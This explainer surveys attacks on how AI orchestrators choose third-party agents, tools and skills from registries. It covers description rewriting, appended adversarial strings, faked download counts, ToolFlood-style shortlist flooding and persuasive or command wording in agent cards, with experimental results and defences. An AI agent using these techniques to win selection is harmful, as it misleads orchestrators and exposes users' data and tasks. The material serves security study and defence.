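# Security of agent selection in shared registries of third-party agents

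## How an orchestrator finds and chooses a third-party agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps, calling on other software when needed. An orchestrator is an AI system that divides a user's task and delegates the parts to other agents. Developers have mostly connected those agents by hand, but orchestrators increasingly look them up in a registry, a shared, searchable list where outside companies and individuals (the providers) publish their agents. Each provider writes a description of what its agent does in ordinary language, and the orchestrator chooses largely on the basis of that description. Researchers in the security of agent selection study how a provider can word a description so that an orchestrator finds, chooses or obeys the wrong agent, and which safeguards make that harder.

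Agents inside one company's system can share logins, rules and an audit trail. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that agents in an open network may share none of these. Such agents can also advertise abilities that nobody can verify.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is the main open standard for handing work from one agent to another. Google released it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM merged a competing protocol into it in August. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), the first stable specification, version 1.0, was frozen on 12 March 2026. On 17 August 2026 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data.

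More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Huawei, for example, uses it to connect Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, with agents inside apps. This use doesn't require an open market of agents from unknown parties, and that market is still small. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 public A2A agents.

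### From a request to an agent at work

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to book a flight to Tokyo, and the orchestrator has no booking agent. It needs an agent card, a machine-readable file in which an A2A provider describes what an agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists three ways to get one. If the orchestrator has the provider's domain name, it can fetch the file agent-card.json from a standard folder on that domain. A developer can also put the card, or its location, in the orchestrator's settings beforehand. Finally, the orchestrator can query a curated registry, which holds many cards and returns those that match.

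Unfamiliar providers compete for selection only in a registry. With a fixed address or direct configuration, someone has usually chosen the provider already, so a persuasive description has less influence on the choice. Its text still reaches the orchestrator's model, however, and can do harm there.

A2A standardises the agent card, but its current specification "does not prescribe a standard API for curated registries", as quoted in the documentation of Emergence AI, a vendor of one such registry. *Agent Discovery Profile* (2026), a working proposal at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, would standardise the listing's metadata and the query format, but not the search method. So each registry's operator decides what text to index, how to rank the results and who may publish. An attack that works against one registry's search may fail against another's.

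According to Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026), Agent Registry entered preview in April 2026, became generally available on 18 June with support for A2A 1.0, and added a preview of listings for standalone skills in July. A company uses the registry to catalogue agents for its own projects, and someone with access has to register each entry. On 17 June, Google and industry partners announced Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a more open specification under which providers publish catalogues on their own domains. Registries then crawl and index those catalogues much as search engines do with web pages, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s open standard for AI agents to discover and verify tools*.

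heise online's *Agentic Resource Discovery* reported that ARD was a version 0.9 draft that month and that Google promised to support it in Agent Registry within months. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* reposts a later article in which Amazon's cloud business describes its own registry as working with ARD. ARD is built on AI Catalog, a common format that lets one file point to agents, MCP servers and skills. Jones (2026), in *The Missing Layer in AI Interoperability*, presents it as a thin layer over the existing registries that is not meant to replace them.

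In Agent Finder (2026), an early draft of the ARD text, the orchestrator sends the registry a sentence such as "find me a flight booking agent" and can add a filter for the type of listing. The registry returns a ranked list in which every entry has a relevance score from 0 to 100. The draft forbids orchestrators from treating that score as a safety or trust rating. In a worked example from Agent Finder's *How Agents Search*, the request "book me a flight to Tokyo" returns an invented listing named Travel Concierge with a score of 95.

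Under the draft, a provider should supply two to five sample queries that its agent ought to answer, and registries use these to compute the score, which measures how close a listing is to a request. The provider therefore writes both a description of the agent and a guess at what requests it will receive. According to API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery*, a later ARD draft keeps both the sample queries and the warning about scores.

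Next the orchestrator reads the cards. Some registries include the full card in the search result, so the orchestrator doesn't have to fetch it separately. Google Cloud's *Quickstart* shows this in its example output for a travel agent. An A2A 1.0 card has 14 fields, eight of them mandatory. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues mark four as free text that a language model will read: the agent's name, its description, its list of skills, and the optional field that names the provider. The other mandatory fields hold technical details such as the version number, the connection addresses and the accepted input formats. An optional cryptographic signature can establish who published a card but not whether its claims are true.

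The skills list is the part of an agent card with the most room for text. Each "skill" is one advertised ability, with its own name, description, tags and sample requests. Ghumare calls the sample requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". An orchestrator reads this list to decide whether to send the agent any work.

Cards from 2025 differ slightly. The file was named agent.json until version 0.3 of the protocol renamed it in July 2025, and throughout that year cards had a single address where version 1.0 has an ordered list of connection options. Atlassian's *Agent Card schema* still gives the earlier file name for Rovo, the company's own agent. These differences matter little for selection, since name, description and skills were also free text in 2025, so experiments on the older cards remain informative.

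The orchestrator now puts the free text into its model's context window (the text the model can read as it works) and decides without human involvement. If it chooses an agent, it sends the task to the address on that agent's card. The remote agent works, may ask for more information, and returns a result. The orchestrator sees the agent's card, a task number and a series of status reports, but not the agent's model, tools or plan.

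### Shortlisted first, then chosen

A registry with thousands of listings has too many to pass to a language model, so researchers usually describe selection as two stages. Much of this field relies on the version in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which was written for tools but applies equally well to agents.

A retriever, the search component, handles the first stage. It turns the request q and every description d into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and it scores each pair by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

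s(q, d) = f(q) · f(d) / (‖f(q)‖ ‖f(d)‖)

Here f is the embedding model, the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and the bars give each list's geometric length. A score near 1 means that the texts' embeddings point in nearly the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but if they had only two, a request at (0.6, 0.8) and a description at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, since both lists have length 1. The retriever keeps the k listings with the highest scores, called the shortlist or top-k.

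The selector, a language model, then reads the request and the k shortlisted texts and chooses one agent. In Shi and colleagues' set-up, its input is a single string containing, in order, an opening instruction, the request, the names and descriptions, and a closing instruction to choose exactly one. Putting the providers' text in the same input as the developer's instructions allows prompt injection, in which a model follows text it received as data as though it were an instruction.

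This example uses four invented agents with invented scores to show how the stages interact. The request is to book a flight to Tokyo, and k is 3.

| Invented agent | What its description offers | s(q, d), illustrative | Shortlisted? | Selector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywren | Searches for and books flights | 0.84 | Yes | Chosen |
| Farelark | Compares air fares, does not book | 0.79 | Yes | Passed over |
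| Tokyo Pocket | Restaurant and sightseeing tips for Tokyo | 0.66 | Yes | Passed over |
| Ombra | "End-to-end mobility management" | 0.52 | No | Never read |

Suppose Ombra is the best flight booker of the four. It still loses, because the marketing language in its description shares little with the request, so the selector never sees it. The word "Tokyo" helps Tokyo Pocket onto the shortlist, but any competent selector would reject it. If Ombra's provider rewrote the description in plain words about booking flights and its score rose to 0.70, Ombra would replace Tokyo Pocket on the shortlist, and the selector would consider it. A dishonest provider could use the same method to get an agent that books nothing onto the shortlist.

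A listing has to pass both stages, so its chance of success is a product:

P(chosen) = P(shortlisted) × P(picked, given that it is shortlisted)

If an agent's description gets it shortlisted 90% of the time, and the orchestrator then chooses it half the time, the agent is selected in 45% of cases. An experiment that places the malicious listing directly on the shortlist measures only the second rate, so its published attack rate overstates what an attacker would achieve in a large registry, where the listing must first reach the shortlist. Shi and colleagues made a similar criticism of earlier attacks that targeted only the selection stage.

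Not every system has both stages. With a handful of listings, a developer can show the model all of them, which is still how most models select tools, according to the Agent Finder draft. A provider then only has to persuade the model. If an orchestrator takes whatever the registry ranks highest, it has effectively set k to 1, and selection depends only on the ranking. Registries may also search by keyword, or weigh signals that a provider cannot write for itself, such as how often others use the agent. The more weight these signals carry, the less the wording of a description can affect selection.

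### What an attacker controls and wants

In most of this research, the attacker is a provider with a listing. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, an attacker registers a domain and publishes a deceptive card from the start, which costs little and requires no break-in. In the second, an attacker takes over a legitimate provider's domain and replaces its card with a malicious one. They rate the takeover as more severe because the attacker inherits the trust the provider had earned, including any place on an approved list.

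An attacker who controls one listing can influence the choice only through that listing's text, and cannot change the orchestrator, the retriever, the selector or anyone else's listing. The malicious card must still follow the protocol's format rules, but this is easy because the rules don't require its statements to be true. The card also contains the agent's connection address, so an attacker who takes over a listing can redirect its tasks to their own server.

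How much the attacker can find out varies more. Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot read the other listings, has no access to the retriever or the selector, cannot send either of them test queries, and does not know k. This attacker has to build a stand-in system and tune the description against it, without knowing whether the result will carry over to the real one. A public registry probably reveals much more, since anyone who can search it can read competing listings and see where their own ranks. Adding a listing may also be easy. Under the Agent Finder draft, solo developers would face "no complex identity ceremony", and new listings are meant to be findable "the moment they are published". These aims are sensible for a young ecosystem, but they leave little time for anyone to check a listing before an orchestrator finds it.

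Attackers want different things, and the goal decides what counts as success.

Some providers manipulate selection only to win business, which is closer to search-engine spam than to hacking and requires no intent to harm. Once chosen, they have a strong incentive to do acceptable work, so the user may never notice that a better agent was passed over.

An attacker who wants private data needs the orchestrator to choose their agent and then send it valuable information. A flight-booking task, for example, may include a name, travel dates, passport details and a means of payment. The agent can steal this data even if it books the flight correctly.

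Another aim is to return bad work. The agent might book an overpriced fare, or return text that misleads the next agent, since orchestrators pass one agent's output to another. A high selection rate shows only that the agent had the opportunity to do this. It takes a separate measurement to show whether the orchestrator or the user catches the bad result.

Finally, an attacker may want the task to fail. Ghumare explains that under A2A 1.0, an agent's caller by default waits until the task ends or pauses for input. An agent that accepts a booking and never finishes it can therefore stall everything that depends on the booking, unless the developer has planned for this. This is also the only goal an attacker may be able to achieve without its agent being chosen, if the agent's description is enough to confuse the model that reads it.

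### Agents, tools and skills

Much of the evidence on these attacks comes from experiments on tools and skills, which registries list in similar ways to agents. For example, the fictional Travel Concierge is an A2A agent in one Agent Finder document and an MCP server in another, and the search works the same for both. Agents, tools and skills differ in how much text the provider controls and in what happens after the orchestrator chooses one. The searchable text in the table comes from Google Cloud's *Search for agents, tools, and skills*.

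| | Agent | Tool | Skill (standalone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider offers | A remote system that takes on a whole task | A specific operation with defined inputs | Written instructions, sometimes with scripts |
| Text that Google Cloud's registry searches | Name, identifier and description, plus the names, descriptions and tags of the abilities on the card | Name, identifier and description of the MCP server, plus the names and descriptions of its tools | In semantic search, the complete instruction file, scripts included |
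| What happens after the choice | The agent receives the task and works out of sight | The orchestrator calls the operation and gets an output | The orchestrator's own model loads the text and follows it |

The basic mechanism carries over best from tools to agents, since for both, a retriever compares embeddings and a selector reads names and descriptions. If wording alone can lift a tool above better tools, there is good reason to expect that it can do the same for an agent. The size of the effect may not carry over. Shi and colleagues' attack works through a tool's name and description, whereas an agent card also lists abilities with sample requests, so a success rate measured in one format is a poor guide to the rate in the other.

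Descriptions are also a poorer guide to agents than to tools. A description can say what a tool does, such as convert currencies, but an agent's competence shows only when it runs. *AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,759 real agents from public platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Google Cloud Marketplace, and judged them by their results on tasks. It then tested 13 retrievers, without an attacker. On concrete, runnable tasks, an average of only 37.5% of the best retriever's top five agents had a passing result. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the team ran each task on just 20 candidates and an agent that never ran could not pass. Even so, honest listings often sound more suitable than the agents are, so a dishonest listing can go unnoticed among them.

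Wrong selections can also expose more with agents than with tools, even when they happen at the same rate. A tool typically receives the inputs its interface specifies, such as an airport code and a date. An agent receives a task in natural language, can ask follow-up questions, and may call tools of its own that the orchestrator never sees.

Experiments on skills need the most careful interpretation. An orchestrator that loads a skill is supposed to follow its instructions, while a description in an agent card is only supposed to inform a choice. A model that obeys malicious text in a skill is therefore using the skill roughly as intended. This is a serious danger for anyone who installs skills from strangers, but it is weak evidence that the same model would obey instructions in an agent card.

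## Getting onto the shortlist by rewriting a description

In a ranking attack, an attacker writes an agent's description so that the retriever scores it above agents that would do the job better. The text may be exaggerated, nonsensical or even accurate. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues use the similar phrase "ranking manipulation" for boasts that sway the orchestrator's model when it reads the cards, which happens after the retriever has produced the shortlist.

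Registries encourage honest providers to work on their wording too. OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, the documentation for ClawHub, advises publishers to put the words people will search for in a listing's name, summary and tags. ClawHub is the public skill registry for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Ombra's rewrite in the flight example was this kind of optimisation, and it helped the user.

A provider with a worse product can make the same edits. In *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days*, Zhang describes publishing 13 video-editing skills in March 2026. Only two appeared in search during the first three days. Zhang then changed names and descriptions but no code, and by the fifth day 12 of the 13 ranked first for some search phrase. One skill rose from outside the top ten to first place when Zhang moved the words "add subtitles" from the third sentence of its description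 to the beginning. Another fell out of the top 15 when Zhang cut its display name from 70 characters to 30, and came back within an hour after Zhang restored the long name. Zhang also published extra skills with search phrases in their names for features that the existing skills already had.

Zhang doesn't compare these skills with the ones they displaced. The rewording helped users if these skills were the best video editors on ClawHub. Otherwise, it had the effect of a ranking attack without any false statements, and a reader couldn't tell from the descriptions which had happened.

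### Why wording alone can raise the score

The similarity score s(q, d) does not depend on what the agent does when it runs, so a provider can raise it by changing only the description.

A single description can also score well on many different requests. Suppose two requests have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A specialist agent whose description has the embedding (1, 0) scores 1.0 on the first request and 0.6 on the second. A description halfway between the two requests, at about (0.89, 0.45), scores 0.89 on both, so it ranks below the specialist on the first request but above it on the second.

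The same holds with hundreds of dimensions. For any set of requests, the direction with the highest average cosine is the average of the requests' embeddings, once each has been scaled to length 1. An attacker who can guess what users in some field will ask can therefore write a description whose embedding is close to that average. But if the example had a second honest specialist at (0.6, 0.8), the halfway description would win none of the requests. How well the attack works depends on how closely honest listings already cover the requests, which varies a lot between experiments.

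Researchers have studied the same weakness in document search. *SentAttack* (2026) adds text to a document until a retriever returns it for a chosen question. In one example, the question is which electric car brand sells the most worldwide. The expected answer is Tesla, but the added text makes the retriever return a document about its rival NIO. The attacker doesn't need to know the retriever's design or training data. The added text can be conspicuous, because the document only has to be retrieved.

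### One deceptive agent among 527 tools

*Skill Description Deception Attack against Task Routing in Internet of Agents* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated search for descriptions that get an agent onto the shortlist. The attacker is an ordinary provider who can read the public listings.

The attacker picks a field, such as law, and collects the descriptions of the agents that serve it. A language model reads these and writes the requests that such agents would probably receive. It also condenses the agents' shared abilities into a first draft of the malicious description, d_m. Then a loop begins. For each sample request q, the attacker works out how far the draft trails the best honest description:

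gap(q) = max s(q, dᵢ) − s(q, d_m)

Here the maximum runs over the honest descriptions dᵢ in the field, and a negative gap means that the draft ranks first. A loss function combines the gaps into one number, and the language model rewrites the draft to lower that number while keeping the text plausible as a listing. Unlike a count of first places, the gaps can show progress before the draft overtakes a rival.

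For the test, He and colleagues took 527 real tools from MCP servers, treated them as agents with A2A-style descriptions, and added one malicious agent. They ran 900 requests, 100 in each of nine subjects, through five ranking methods. One of these, BM25, is a classic keyword method that ranks agents by the terms their descriptions share with the request. The other four are embedding models. The table shows the share of requests for which the malicious agent ranked first under the automated attack and four simpler strategies.

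| Ranking method | Generic description of the field | Impersonating a real agent | Exaggerated abilities | Keyword stuffing | Automated rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 4% | 7% | 10% | 68% |
| E5 | 1% | 10% | 11% | 26% | 50% |
| BGE | 3% | 40% | 44% | 58% | 68% |
| Qwen3 Embedding 8B | 0% | 24% | 31% | 31% | 67% |
| BCE | 1% | 24% | 39% | 39% | 75% |

The highest figure, 98%, came from algebra questions ranked by BGE. The malicious agent reached the top three or top five even more often, which would be enough to get it onto the shortlist when a selector reads several candidates.

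Keyword stuffing does worst under BM25, even though BM25 is the only method that matches keywords. This is probably because exam questions rarely contain the labels of their field. An algebra question may never use the word "algebra", but an attacker who rewrites the description against sample questions will pick up the words that do occur.

All 900 requests were exam questions because He and colleagues drew them from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge. The honest listings were tools for different work. Those in the paper's illustration make mind maps and Venn diagrams or aid step-by-step reasoning, and none is well suited to a question about contract law. For many of the requests, the malicious agent was probably the only listing that offered to answer such questions.

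A generic description of the field came first in at most 3% of cases, so not just any description could win. But the experiment lacks the most important comparison, an honest agent that answers algebra questions and has a well-written description. If that agent also came first 98% of the time, we could conclude little more from the figure than that the retriever had found the one relevant listing. A pool with 20 competent law agents would be a much harder test, and closer to the market that attackers would face.

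He and colleagues also don't explain how the attacker, who has no privileged access to the embedding model, gets the similarity scores that every pass through the loop needs. If the team tuned each description on the same model that later ranked it, the results are an upper limit on what an attacker who has to guess could achieve.

The comparison between strategies is more dependable, because all five were tested on the same requests against the same rivals. Automated rewriting performed best under every method, and by a wide margin under all but BGE. The test covered only ranking, with no language model making a final choice and no defences.

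### Appending text to real skills

A separate experiment from May 2026 used a tougher test, in which the competing skills did the same kind of work. The researchers took 100 skills from ClawHub, 20 each for email, travel, tax, health and prompt writing. They added a short string of text to the end of a skill's instruction file without changing its function, then ranked the altered skill against the top 20 in its category.

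They built the strings in two ways. In the first, a language model proposes several continuations of the string, an embedding model scores the whole file with each one, and the search keeps the best few and extends those. This method needs only the similarity scores. The second uses the embedding model's gradients to find the words that raise the score most, so it works only on models that anyone can download.

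The best results came from tuning the strings on text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model, and ranking with the same model. The altered skills won 86% of pairwise comparisons, reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%, and rose 6.7 places on average. A skill placed at random in a list of this length would reach the top ten about half the time, so the 80% rate is a real gain but a smaller one than it first appears.

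The same search was far less effective against two open models from the BGE family. Even when the researchers tuned and tested the altered skills on the same model, the skills reached the top ten only 58% and 52% of the time and rose by about one place.

Strings tuned on one model mostly worked poorly on another. Strings that the researchers tuned on the larger BGE model won 80% of pairwise comparisons under OpenAI's model, but reached the top ten only about as often as chance. They raised the similarity score by just 1.3%, compared with 16.4% for strings tuned directly on OpenAI's model. A tiny gain can evidently win a pairwise comparison without moving the skill far up a list. In the other direction, from OpenAI's model to the BGE models, the altered skills did slightly worse than the originals. Strings from the gradient method transferred better, reaching the top ten under OpenAI's model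 in about 60% of cases.

An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing which embedding model a registry uses. *SDO*, a blog post whose author read ClawHub's public source code in March 2026, names the registry's model as text-embedding-3-small, which any developer can pay to use.

A human reviewer would notice the published examples of these strings at once, because they are runs of disconnected words at the end of an otherwise normal file. The rewritten descriptions from He and colleagues, by contrast, are meant to pass for ordinary listings.

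### What popularity adds

Similarity is only one part of a skill's rank on ClawHub. The formula in *SDO* is

score = vector + lexical + 0.08 × ln(1 + downloads)

The vector term is the similarity between the request and the skill's text. The lexical term is a bonus of up to 2.5 for search words that appear in the listing's names. The logarithm is natural, because the bonus in the post for a skill with 100 downloads is 0.37, which equals 0.08 × ln(101).

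Take two skills with the same lexical bonus, A with few downloads and B with many. A ranks above B when

vector(A) − vector(B) > 0.08 × ln[(1 + downloads of B) / (1 + downloads of A)]

A vector gain of g offsets a download ratio of e^(g/0.08). A gain of 0.08 therefore offsets a 2.7-fold gap in downloads, and a gain of 0.18 offsets a tenfold gap.

If the 16.4% rise in the ClawHub experiment is a relative gain and the skill started from a similarity of 0.5 (an illustrative figure), the attacker gains 0.082. By this formula, that is enough to overtake a skill with 2.8 times as many downloads. A 3% gain, typical of the less successful attacks, would add only 0.015, enough to overtake a skill with about 20% more downloads.

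Real gaps are often wider than that. Among the experiment's 20 email skills, the most popular had 41,665 downloads and the median skill about 1,950. The median skill would need an extra 0.24 of similarity to match the most popular one, three times the gain from the best attack. A newly published skill starts even further behind, trailing a rival with 848 downloads (the typical median across the five categories) by 0.54. Wording in the body of the file is unlikely to close that gap.

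*SDO* reports that a skill gets a bonus of 1.4 if its slug, the short name in its web address, exactly matches the search. A rival without that match would need about 40 million downloads to make up the difference through popularity. Zhang also found that skills with the search phrase in the slug scored above 3.0, while the rest never got much above 2.0.

On 22 March 2026, OpenClaw increased the advantage of having the search phrase in a skill's slug. Zhang, in *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm*, reports that search now looks for an exact slug match before it compares embeddings. Overnight, Zhang lost the ten first places won through description wording and kept the two held by skills with the search phrase in their slugs. Zhang regained the ten by republishing those skills with only the version numbers changed, so rebuilding the search index probably caused the loss more than the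 new rule did.

Popularity also enters the calculation late. In the March 2026 code, ClawHub first pulled roughly the 75 skills closest to the request by embedding and only then added the bonuses. A popular skill outside those 75 got no benefit from its downloads unless its slug matched the search exactly. OpenClaw still gives popularity a minor role. Its *API and trust* describes downloads as "a small log-scaled prior and tie-breaker", and *HTTP API* adds that the bonus is capped.

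Some evidence suggests that considering popularity improves results when nobody is cheating. The package index for the programming language Go used to rank its embedding search results by similarity alone. Go's *internal/postgres*, a note on a change to the search code, explains that obscure packages crowded well-known ones out of the top results. The developers responded by fetching the nearest matches first, then reordering them by similarity and popularity combined.

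Download counts are useful only if people can't fake them, and people have faked them on ClawHub at least twice. Early in 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly pushed a skill past 4,000 downloads by requesting the file in a loop, as O'Reilly told the technology news site The Stack. The registry did not limit repeated requests at the time. OpenClaw had added limits by March, but *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, describes a leftover function that bypassed them. Silverfort used the function to add more than 20,000 downloads to a test skill, which rose to the top of its category. Over the next six days, the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities. Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks, and the agent picked the test skill because it had the highest score. OpenClaw fixed the flaw within a day of Silverfort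 reporting it.

The logarithm stops the most popular skills from becoming unbeatable, but it also makes this kind of fraud easier, because the first few downloads count far more than later ones. Under the formula, the first 100 downloads are worth 0.37, while O'Reilly's 4,000 would be worth 0.66 and Silverfort's 20,000 would be worth 0.79. An attacker who can fake 100 downloads therefore gains more than the best appended string did. Giving downloads more weight wouldn't solve the problem, because a company that can install its own listing on all its customers' machines would then rise in the ranking without anyone having chosen it.

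Popularity is therefore a decent obstacle to an attacker who can only write text, but it gives almost no protection against one who can send unlimited requests to the registry's download counter.

### Crowding out the honest listings

When an attacker publishes only one malicious listing, a good selector can still choose an honest one. In *ToolFlood*, Jawad and Brunel (2026) published enough malicious listings to fill the whole shortlist, leaving the selector no honest alternative.

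They call this top-k domination and measure it as the share of requests for which the attacker holds all k places. It happens whenever the attacker's k-th best listing scores higher than the best honest one. In the flight example, where k is 3 and Skywren scores 0.84, the attacker needs three listings above 0.84. If the attacker has only two, Skywren stays on the shortlist in third place and the selector can still pick it.

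ToolFlood reuses each decoy for many requests, because publishing a separate set for every possible request would take a huge number of listings. The attacker repeatedly draws 20 sample requests from a pool of 100 and has a language model invent ten tools that are relevant to all 20. A thousand rounds produce 10,000 candidates. A candidate covers a request if the two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on a stand-in embedding model. The attacker picks the candidate that covers the most requests, then repeatedly adds the one that contributes most to the remaining coverage, until every sample request has k decoys covering it.

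Jawad and Brunel tested tools rather than agents. Their larger catalogue, ToolBench, has 11,759 tools, and the shortlist held five. For each of ten task areas, the attack needed an average of 145 invented tools, about 1.2% of the catalogue. These tools filled the entire shortlist for 91% of new requests in those areas. The selectors (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) chose one of the attacker's tools 95 to 96% of the time. Adding 200 invented tools not aimed at these requests never filled a shortlist, so the number of tools alone doesn't explain the result.

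These selectors are well behind the best current models, but that matters less here than in most experiments, because even a very capable selector has no good option when all five shortlisted tools are malicious. It can only decline to choose, as GPT-4o did in 7% of cases when the attacker had 100 tools in the catalogue, and the user's task still fails.

Smaller floods also often work. With GPT-4o-mini as selector, five invented tools won 64% of requests, though they filled the shortlist for only 31%. Ten tools won 81% and filled the shortlist for 61%. Results for 30 tools are less consistent. Jawad and Brunel report domination of 84% in one test on ToolBench, but their breakdown by task area, also with 30 tools, averages only 41%, ranging from 16% for financial requests to 72% for air quality.

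Competition from honest tools explains part of that spread. Domination tended to be higher where the nearest honest tool was a poorer match for the requests, as expected from the geometry, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and based on only ten areas. Requests to validate an email address had the closest honest matches, and the attacker filled the shortlist for only 30% of them. This is consistent with the suspicion that He and colleagues' exam questions were an easy target.

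ToolFlood's listings transferred well between embedding models, unlike the strings in the ClawHub experiment. Jawad and Brunel tuned 30 tools on a small open model and tested them on three others, including one trained to find tools. The attacker still filled the shortlist for 73 to 87% of requests. This is probably because the listings are ordinary sentences about the task, which any competent embedding model will place near it. The effect of a string of disconnected words depends more on the quirks of one model.

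A longer shortlist means the attacker needs more listings. When the attacker planned for five places and the system used ten, domination fell to 52%. To get back to 82%, the attacker needed 311 listings instead of 145. Even at 52% domination, the selector chose a malicious tool for 80% of requests, because partial flooding still gives the attacker most of the options.

Jawad and Brunel then tried six defences, one at a time, against 100 invented tools with GPT-4o as the selector.

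| Defence | Shortlist entirely malicious | Malicious tool chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Prompt-injection filter (Llama Prompt Guard) | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Keyword and embedding search combined | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Reordering for diversity | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Adding reputation to the score | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two tools per provider | 0% | 41.4% |

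The injection filter made no difference because the descriptions contain no instructions for it to detect. Removing near-duplicates did little because the invented tools aren't copies of one another.

Reordering for diversity goes further by penalising resemblance to what is already on the list. The method, maximal marginal relevance, fills each place with the listing that has the highest value of

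λ × s(q, d) − (1 − λ) × (similarity of d to the most similar listing already chosen)

Jawad and Brunel set λ to 0.5, which weights relevance and novelty equally. This more than halved domination and returned honest tools to many of the shortlists. But an invented tool often kept first place, because the penalty can't apply until the list already contains a tool. GPT-4o still chose malicious tools three times out of four.

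The reputation test strongly favored honest tools. The score was 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × reputation, with reputation set at 1 for every honest tool and 0.3 for the attacker's. The attacker's tool therefore needed 0.3 more cosine similarity to match an honest one, far more than any attack on wording gained in the ClawHub experiment, yet it still won most requests. A real registry would also have to work out which providers deserve a low score, and a new honest provider might look much like an attacker.

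The limit per provider worked best. It held the attacker to two of the five places on the shortlist, and GPT-4o then chose a malicious tool 41% of the time, about as often as if it had picked at random. But in this test the attacker published everything from a single account. With three accounts, the attacker could take all five places again, so the limit depends on how well the registry controls who can open an account.

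## Winning the final choice with persuasive wording

Once a listing is on the shortlist, its description can also influence the selector. Framing bias is a selector's tendency to prefer one of two listings that do the same job because of how its description is worded. A provider can exploit it with ordinary advertising, such as a claim to be the best flight-booking agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues put boasts and commands in the same class of attack, since both bias the choice without changing what the agent does. Commands bring other dangers too, but experiments don't always separate them from boasts, because a single added sentence often both praises a listing and asks the model to choose it.

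LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes a demonstration on agent cards from when A2A was new. A consultant on LevelBlue's SpiderLabs security team set up four dummy agents and a host model that chose among them by reading their cards. One agent repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth belonged to the attacker, and its card claimed that it did everything well and should get every task. The consultant asked for the value of one pound in US dollars. In its written reasoning, the model identified the currency converter as the direct match, but it chose the attacker's agent for its supposed versatility and priority.

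The title adapts "man in the middle", the term for an attacker who secretly intercepts traffic between two parties. Here, an attacker who has taken over one agent rewrites its card to attract tasks meant for the others, and can then copy the user's data or return a false exchange rate. The consultant reports one request to one unnamed model, which shows that the attack can work but not how often. The card also combined a boast with a command, so we can't tell from the demonstration which mattered.

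### Two listings for the same tool

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers offer the selector two listings for the same tool and edit only one description. Neither choice is better for the user, so a selector that ignored persuasive wording would choose each listing equally often on average. The experiment must also swap the order of the listings, because many models favour a particular position. The framing effect is then

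effect = ½ × [P(edited listing chosen when first) + P(edited listing chosen when second)] − ½

For example, if a model chose the edited listing 95% of the time when it came first and 65% of the time when it came second, the average would be 80% and the effect of order would be 30 percentage points.

The order in which tools are listed can strongly affect which one a model uses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two tools with identical descriptions. It used the first correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first in 77% of cases and never used the second. An experimenter who doesn't swap the tools' order could easily mistake the effect of position for the effect of new wording.

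Comparing tools that do the same thing isolates the effect of wording, but it is unlike choosing from a real registry. The model has no other basis for choosing between identical tools, so even a slight cue can decide the choice. Real shortlists usually hold more than two listings, and those listings differ in what they can do. The user also loses nothing when a model picks one of two identical tools, unless the chosen tool's provider is malicious. These tests therefore measure how easily wording sways a choice between equal tools. Researchers need listings that differ in ability to test whether wording can make a model choose a worse agent.

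Faghih and colleagues' main experiment used 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark of tool use. Each request came with one tool that could handle it. They added a copy of that tool with an edited description and ran every request twice, switching the order of the two tools. The table shows each model's number of calls to the edited tool divided by its number of calls to the original, counting only calls with correct arguments.

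| Change to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Request to use the tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Claim to be the most effective tool | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Both of these in one sentence | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Name of a well-known technology company | 1.2 to 1.4 | About 1 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Longer rewrite | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

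The boast swayed both models more than the request did, so the effect doesn't depend on telling the model what to do. Among softer claims, GPT-4.1 responded strongly to a claim of active maintenance and somewhat to famous names, while Qwen2.5-7B barely responded to the names.

The ratio of edited to original tool usage overstates the effect of the combined edits. With the single sentence, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. With the combined edits, it used the edited tool in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%. Usage of the edited tool fell slightly, and the ratio rose only because usage of the original fell by a larger proportion. GPT-4.1 handled about 80% of requests correctly in either case, as expected when the competing tools are the same.

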